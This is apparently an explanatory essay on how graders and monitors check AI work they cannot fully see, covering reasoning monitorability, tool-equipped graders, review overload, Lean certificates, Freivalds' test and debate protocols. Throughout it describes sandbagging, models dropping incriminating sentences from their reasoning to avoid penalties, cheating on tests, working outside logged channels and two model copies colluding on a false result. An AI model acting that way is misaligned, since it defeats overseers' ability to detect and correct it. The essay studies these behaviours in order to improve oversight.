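A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0.

GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better as a monitor when it could read the reasoning or the full context than when it saw only actions. Scores also generally rose with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI expects many highly destructive acts to be detectable from actions alone, but a model that deliberately does badly on a test can look just like one that can't do better. Kirgis and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered underperforming on a capability test, then answered honestly. A grader who saw only the answer could not have known that o3 had considered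 this.

Written reasoning can't replace the rest of the record, however. In a test of whether the model had permission for an action, OpenAI found that the model sometimes relied on approval the user gave in a later message, which the monitor couldn't see because it read only the reasoning.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar advantage in reading the reasoning of two much smaller models. A looped model passes its text through the same layers several times before writing the next token, so it can compute more without writing more. On one judgement task, the actions-only score for the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 93.46% with four loops to 31.82% with eight. For the 2.6-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 95.60% to 98.72%, so extra loops don't always make a model harder to monitor.

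These experiments test partial observation directly by hiding either the model's reasoning or its tool calls and their outputs. None of them varies whether the monitor can see what happens inside a tool. A full-context monitor reading the report about Priya would see the model's reasoning, its script and the printed total of \$12,000, but not the \$1,400 refund.

### Giving the grader tools

A grader reading Priya's expense records could miss one refund among 2,000 lines, but with a code interpreter it could add up charges and refunds separately for all 20 employees in a few seconds. File access would let it read a saved function such as `over_budget`, and a search engine would let it check whether a cited page supports a claim.

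Some evidence suggests that active checking helps. Gorbett and Jana's verifier was much better at catching wrong answers in school mathematics when it solved the problems itself, although it had no outside tool.

Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that used tools to check their own work, for example by writing tests or comparing several search results, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and an agent may be more likely to reach the checking stage when the task is already going well. The agents were also checking their own work, so the result is little evidence of how much a separate grader would gain.

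A tool helps only if the grader uses it well. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs but still accepted many wrong ones. The models in the chess study misread correct output from their tools.

A grader can also repeat the model's mistake, for example by rerunning `over_budget`. Writing its own script would help only if that script subtracted refunds. A better check would compare Priya's total with something the original script didn't produce, such as the company's bank statement.

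When a grader has tools, part of its work is hidden too, as the agent's is. If the grader ran a script and reported only that the total was correct, a developer relying on that verdict couldn't see how the grader had checked it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the agent's work. For a grader with tools, it would make sense to log its code and tool outputs too.

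### What closer grading costs

The attempts that Kapoor and colleagues ran produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. A person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 125,000 hours, or more than 60 working years, to get through them. Much of this text is probably repeated, because an agent's software usually resends the whole conversation with each call, but even without the repeats it would be far too much for a person to read.

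Models can do most of the reading, but this takes extra compute. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now monitors all tool-using work by Astra in its external deployment, "with significant compute cost", though the overview doesn't give a figure.

Long tasks make this kind of monitoring more useful but also more expensive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained for long-running work and was using internally on a limited scale. The model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, then restored it after adding monitoring of whole runs.

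Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs takes little compute compared with running more tests, because a judge needs to read a log only a few times, while the agent processes much of the same text at every step. They also argue that looking for one specified behaviour is easier than completing the task, so a model that would be an unreliable agent may still be a good judge. This second argument is most convincing when the evaluator already knows what to look for. They advise comparing the judge's labels with human ones on examples that the evaluator didn't use to write the rubric.

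False alarms add to the work of review. If 10 of 10,000 runs contain serious misbehaviour, a monitor that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms.

$$9 + 0.01 \times 9{,}990 \approx 109$$

Someone has to investigate about 109 runs to find the nine with a real problem. If the monitor flagged 5% of the runs without a problem, they would have to investigate more than 500.

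### When people can't keep up

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied what happened to human checking at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the code. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

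The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so reviewers had about twice as much to check.

| Share of pull requests with… | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

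Combining the shares with the growth in volume implies that the number of pull requests with a commented human review still rose by about two thirds, but the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The reviewers could have read the code in any of these changes, so lack of access doesn't explain why so many went unreviewed.

The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. It didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. point out that these measures can miss defects, serious incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI. It shows that human checking can fall behind AI output but doesn't establish how much harm this does.

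Evidence from public software projects is mixed on whether pull requests made with AI get less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For accounts the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

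*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. But when people do review AI-written code, they may spend longer on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. He et al. found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from their first human review to merging or closure.

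### When the model trains on what the grader reads

Showing a grader more can also change what the model puts in the record. Suppose the model writes in its reasoning, "I haven't checked how refunds are recorded, but the total looks plausible." A grader who reads this would probably lower the score. Training then favours attempts that avoid the penalty, which the model can do by checking the refunds or by leaving out the sentence. If the grader can't see the refunds, both earn the same score, and leaving out the sentence is less work. The model could end up making the same mistake without the warning.

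OpenAI therefore aims to keep written reasoning away from graders whose scores train the model, while letting monitors read it. METR, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning, considers this policy a good safety practice because it gives the model less reason to conceal its intentions.

OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow the policy. It found that model graders had seen the reasoning during some of its recent models' training. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, examined OpenAI's evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*).

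OpenAI says it is fairly confident that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, was not trained under significant direct pressure of this kind. Yet Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If OpenAI is right about the training, hiding reasoning from graders isn't enough to keep it informative.

Much of the decline seems to come from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared. The gap remained in two tests where the experimenters' changes had influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave another explanation that seemed independent of those changes. Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can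 manage this way may be about ten times longer than before.

The full-context monitor generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the actions-only monitor did better. The actions-only monitor did better in two tests because Astra more often acknowledged in its answers the hint it had used, and in another because Astra hid its misbehaviour less skilfully. A higher monitoring score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is more open.

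Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning became unreadable. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain why Astra can control the content of its written reasoning better than earlier models. This doesn't directly address why Astra's reasoning became shorter.

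OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. But a drop in flags is weaker evidence when monitors have also become less able to detect misbehaviour. METR would similarly worry that GPT-5.6 Sol's successors had learned to avoid detection if they misbehaved much less than Sol. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because the cheating suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour.

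### What to show, and to whom

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so a shortcut that works on the benchmark isn't necessarily a success. An agent that finds a benchmark's answers online has shown that it can search, but it won't find the answer to a customer's new problem in the same place. Better tests would remove some shortcuts, but designers can't foresee all of them.

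That is a strong case for reading the full record during evaluation, where the verdict doesn't directly train the model. In training, it matters who produced each part of the record. The model writes its own reasoning and can learn to leave things out. But the developer's application supplies the expense records, and it can log Priya's refund regardless of what the model writes. A training grader with that log could penalise the wrong total directly, and the model could no longer avoid the penalty by leaving a sentence out of its reasoning.

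Even a tool's log can miss some of the model's work. The model chooses which tools to call and what its scripts print, so it could learn to work in places the log doesn't cover. Lang and colleagues' example of the discarded error messages shows how training can reward this. It is therefore safer for the developer's application to record calls and results than to rely on what the script prints.

Withholding a model's reasoning from training graders also has a drawback, because a grader might reward a correct answer that the model reached by a lucky guess, which the reasoning would have revealed. Developers who follow OpenAI's policy accept some of these mistakes to keep the reasoning useful for monitoring.

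Monitors can also put pressure on a model indirectly. If developers keep changing the training until the monitor raises fewer flags, they may choose a model that looks better without behaving better. This pressure should be weaker than the pressure from reinforcement learning, because developers compare a few versions of the model rather than score every attempt, but it grows with each round of changes.

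OpenAI is looking for ways to get evidence that depends less on written reasoning, including monitors that read a model's internal activity and training that encourages models to confess. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well outside training. It hasn't said what the limit is.

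## Can a weak grader check hidden work without repeating it?

Reading a full record takes a long time, and sometimes no record exists. For some tasks, a grader can instead check the result with much less work than it took to produce. Computer scientists developed many of these checks decades before language models existed. Some of them protect even a very weak grader against a model that is lying.

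### Answers that come with their own evidence

Suppose a model's answer is that 1,111,111 isn't prime. A grader working by hand could try dividing it by each prime in turn, but the first 51 would fail before it reached 239. If the answer also states that 239 × 4,649 = 1,111,111, the grader needs only one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, extra information that makes a claim easy to check. The model may have found them with a long search, a saved file or a lucky guess, but the same multiplication checks the claim in each case, so the grader needs neither the transcript nor the execution record.

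The count of 664,579 primes below ten million doesn't have such a convenient certificate. The model could list the primes, but the grader would also have to know that none were missing. To show that, the model would have to give a factor for each of the more than nine million composite numbers, and checking those factors would take about as much work as running the sieve again.

A machine-checked proof is a much more powerful kind of certificate. In the programming language Lean, people or models can write a mathematical proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step, so checking the proof takes no ingenuity even when finding it took a great deal.

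In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so readers can't see most of the work.

OpenAI's math manuscripts cover 372 problems, and about 42% of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI warns that some of the others could have issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 more within four days. They consider repairs normal in research mathematics. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos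 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions.

### Nine lines in place of 199 pages

One of the manuscripts is a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement of its main result takes nine lines of Lean and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the result is true can read those nine lines and let a computer check the proof.

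Somebody has to read the formal statements and their definitions, because Lean checks only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If a model defined "prime" to mean "odd", Lean would accept a valid proof that 9 is prime. Using the shared library's definitions leaves less room for this kind of mistake or trick. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the release, nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

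A Lean proof can also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the result and another 17 to write and check the Lean version, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result has a checked proof, but the paper's argument is still unchecked.

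### Testing a billion multiplications at random

Some calculations are easy to check even without a certificate. Suppose a model's tool multiplies two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each a 1,000-by-1,000 grid of numbers, and reports their product $C$. To get one entry of $C$, the schoolbook method multiplies each number in a row of $A$ by the matching number in a column of $B$ and adds the results. That takes 1,000 multiplications for each of a million entries, or a billion in total.

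In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker way to check the answer. The grader picks a list $r$ of 1,000 random zeros and ones, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

The grader first computes $Br$, a list of 1,000 numbers, and then multiplies $A$ by that list. It never has to multiply two full matrices. Each of the three products takes about a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million.

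If $C$ is correct, the two sides always match. A small example shows what happens when it isn't:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If $r$ is (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the grader catches the error. If $r$ is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), so the grader misses the error. The grader catches it whenever the second number in $r$ is 1, which happens half the time.

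The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. Let $D = AB - C$, so that a wrong product gives $D$ at least one entry $d$ that isn't zero. Suppose that entry is in column $j$. The matching entry of $Dr$ is $d \times r_j$ plus a sum that doesn't depend on $r_j$. Whatever that sum is, the total can't be zero both when $r_j$ is 0 and when it is 1. A wrong product therefore passes one round with a probability of at most one half, and passes twenty independent rounds with a probability of at most

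$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}$$

Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the original billion.

The grader needs the two matrices and the reported product, but no record of what the tool did. The model must commit to $C$ before it learns $r$, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. If the grader always used a list of ones, for example, it would only compare row sums, and would miss a row with one entry 5 too high and another 5 too low. The test also needs exact arithmetic, since rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the product is correct.

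Freivalds' test is far better than an ordinary spot check. A grader who recalculated one random entry of $C$ would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single error, whereas each round of the test has a 50% chance. The test works because matrix multiplication lets the grader combine all the entries into one comparison. Cryptographers have found ways to extend random checks to almost any program, but these usually make the program take much more computation to run.

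### When the checker makes mistakes

Freivalds' test relies on the grader doing its own arithmetic correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes the case where the grader is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The person questions a model about a fixed claim, and the model may say anything to get the claim accepted. Only checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim count as evidence.

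Let $q$ be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person does correctly, and let $c$ be the lowest probability that the person does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. The probability that it passes is then at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

For one round of Freivalds' test, $q$ is 0.5. If the person does 99% of rounds correctly, $\bar q$ is 0.505. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the product of the $\bar q$ values for the passed checks is no more than a chosen limit. A 5% limit takes five rounds, because $0.505^5$ is about 3.3%. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc prove that the probability of accepting a false claim is then no higher than the limit, however the model adapts its answers.

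Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected, because the model may answer inadequately or the person may make a mistake. The paper's second theorem puts a lower bound on how often the person accepts a true claim. The bound is the product, across all checks, of the probability that the model answers adequately and the probability that the person checks correctly.

In one worked example, the person should accept at most 5% of wrong matrix products and at least 90% of correct ones:

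| Method | Wrong products accepted, at most | Correct products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly, once | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' test | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five rounds meet both targets, but this result depends on invented figures for how hard each method is. When Zhang, Foster and Sedoc halve the assumed mental load of multiplying directly, that method meets both targets too. A person also shouldn't simply copy a computer's procedure, because at the same error rates, twenty rounds would be guaranteed to accept only about 69% of correct products.

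Checks that each cover only a small part of a claim are much less efficient. For example, a conference schedule might have to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the person checks one requirement at random each time and is right 90% of the time, reaching the 5% limit takes more than 300 passed checks. Checking the whole list twice would take 200 checks and would miss a single conflict only about 1% of the time, if the person's mistakes were independent.

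The study includes conversations between models but had no human participants. One model answered a question, and a second accepted, rejected or challenged the answer. The table shows how often the second model accepted the original answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond is the set of difficult science questions from the experiment on weak critics, and Humanity's Last Exam is a harder set of expert questions.

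| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (14.9%) | 101 of 151 (66.9%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4.4%) | 83 of 153 (54.2%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |

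On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. In separate tests on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though this difference could be due to chance.

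The checking models chose their own questions and had no checks with known error rates. These conversations therefore don't test the theorems, but they suggest that questioning a model isn't enough if the questioner can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Finding the first disagreement

Two parties can also run the same program and let the grader settle any disagreement. This method, called refereed computation, comes from the cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum. The grader accepts the result if both parties report the same one, and otherwise looks for the first step where their runs differ.

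Suppose a program adds up eight expenses. One party reports a total of \$3,010 and the other \$3,110. The grader asks each for its running total after step 4, and both report \$1,670, so the disagreement must start later. After step 6, one reports \$2,520 and the other \$2,620. After step 5, both report \$1,920. They therefore disagree about step 6, which adds a \$600 expense. The grader does this one sum and gets \$2,520, which shows that the second party is wrong.

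Each question halves the range of steps where the disagreement could have started. A dispute over a program with $2^{20}$ steps, or just over a million, takes 20 rounds of questions, after which the grader runs one step itself. Doubling the program's length adds only one round. The prime-counting sieve crosses out and counts numbers more than 30 million times, so a dispute about its result would take about 25 rounds.

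The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the program is deterministic, meaning the same input always leads to the same steps. Otherwise, two honest parties could disagree.

The parties must also commit to their intermediate states before the questions start, so that neither can change its claims as the grader narrows the search. Each can send a short cryptographic fingerprint of the program's memory after every step, rather than a full copy, and later reveal only the part that the disputed step uses. The fingerprint lets the grader confirm that this part hasn't changed.

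Finally, at least one party must be honest. If both report the same false result, the grader sees no dispute and accepts the result. Two copies of one model might do this if they had learned to cooperate, so a system the model can't influence should do the second run. That system has to repeat all the work, even though the grader doesn't.

### When some steps need human judgement

The grader can't run a step such as deciding whether a \$300 dinner counts as travel. Suppose a program makes 2,000 decisions like this, one for each line of an expense list, and adds up the travel expenses. Two debaters could each predict what a person would decide about every line. If their totals differed, the grader could use the same questions to find a line they disagreed about, and ask a person about that line.

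Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras developed a general theory of such cases, called doubly-efficient debate. Its main result, according to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), is that under suitable assumptions a judge can verify any polynomial-time computation with a constant number of human judgements, so a longer computation doesn't require more of them. A computation is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, which is true of most programs that people run in practice.

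The debate is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power and the judge needs even less. Earlier theory allowed the honest debater to be far more powerful than any real computer.

The theory defines a correct answer as whatever the person judges to be correct, so if the person says the dinner was travel, it was. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc instead assume that the claim is true or false whatever the person thinks, and that the person may check it badly. The debate experiments with logic puzzles showed that real judges can make mistakes even with the evidence in front of them.

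A dishonest debater might split a false claim into so many plausible pieces that nobody could find the flawed one in a reasonable time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) address this problem with prover–estimator debate, in which one debater proposes the pieces and the other estimates the probability that each is right. They prove that the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that small changes in these probabilities don't change the overall answer. Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse protocols that use a single model instead of two debaters. These are all mathematical results about idealised debaters and judges, and they don't measure how well real ones would do.

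### Training a verifier to ask questions

In the methods described so far, people designed the grader's questions in advance. Hammond and Adam-Day study whether a weak model, the verifier, can learn which questions to send to a stronger one, the prover. They use the standard definition of an interactive proof, in which the verifier must accept correct claims with high probability when the prover is honest, and reject false ones with high probability whatever the prover does.

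In theory, a verifier can check much more if it can ask questions. With a single message from the prover, it can check problems that have short certificates. Follow-up questions let it check any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. It can check even more by questioning two provers that can't talk to each other, because it can compare their answers.

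Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a particular training game produces a valid interactive proof whenever the players find its best solution. The verifier commits to a way of asking questions and judging answers, aiming to minimize its worst-case error, and the prover responds as well as it can. Ordinary training reduces the average error instead and may never find the best solution, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a verifier trained this way.

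In the main experiment, a GPT-4o-mini verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from GPT-4o provers. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically made by changing about seven characters. Training both models with the best question-and-answer methods raised the verifier's accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone.

Some of that advantage came from a flaw in how Hammond and Adam-Day had trained the lone verifier. It had started out rejecting too many programs, and the training made this worse. When they corrected the problem, the lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the question-and-answer methods changed little, so the advantage must have shrunk. However, the correction reduced the share of programs that the verifiers got wrong on all ten attempts.

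The verifier could read the whole program, so this experiment tests a capability gap rather than hidden work. For a hidden calculation, the verifier would need to learn to ask questions whose answers it could check without seeing the calculation, as in Freivalds' test. The experiment doesn't show whether a language model can find such questions by itself.

### A correct run of the wrong program

Suppose two honest computers run the budget script that adds refunds instead of subtracting them. They agree at every step, and both report that Priya spent \$12,000. Both run the script correctly, so the grader has no dispute to settle. Somebody could also write a valid Lean proof that the script adds up all the amounts and prints the name of everyone whose total is over the limit, but Priya's total would still be wrong.

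To catch this mistake, somebody has to specify that refunds reduce spending. Whoever writes the specification can easily overlook that rule, as the model did when writing the script. But a short specification is easier to review than 2,000 expense lines, just as nine lines of Lean are easier for mathematicians to review than 199 pages. These checks are most useful when the task is easy to describe precisely but hard to carry out.

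Live web searches cause a different problem, because a second party can't repeat them exactly. The developer's application can save the pages a search returned, and both parties can then use them as a fixed input to replay everything the program did with them. Replaying the work doesn't prove that the pages came from the web, so the grader still has to trust whoever saved them. It also doesn't show that their contents are accurate.

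Calls to subagents raise the same difficulty, and the application can save their replies too. Replaying the program with those saved replies would show how the program used them, but not whether the subagents did their work properly.

Judgements of quality have no certificate. Some readers of OpenAI's mathematics release were unhappy with manuscripts for reasons that Lean can't check. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, described some of the writing as AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University reported that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true, but not that it is important or that the paper explains it well. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc exclude creative work, personal preferences and contested judgements from their guarantees.

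Many tasks combine work that a grader can check in these ways with work that it can't. Suppose a model looks up exchange rates online, decides which expenses count as travel, adds them up and recommends a new travel policy:

| Part of the task | How a weak grader could check it | What it would still have to trust or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up exchange rates | Replay the program from saved web pages | Whether the saved pages are genuine and correct |
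| Deciding what counts as travel | Ask a person about a line that two debaters dispute | Whether the person is right, and whether one debater is honest |
| Adding up the expenses | Compare two runs and check the first step that differs | Whether the program handles refunds properly |
| Recommending a policy | No comparable check | Whether the recommendation is sensible |

A developer could use the first three checks in training, which would give the model a strong incentive to do those parts well. The model would still learn to write recommendations that persuade the grader.
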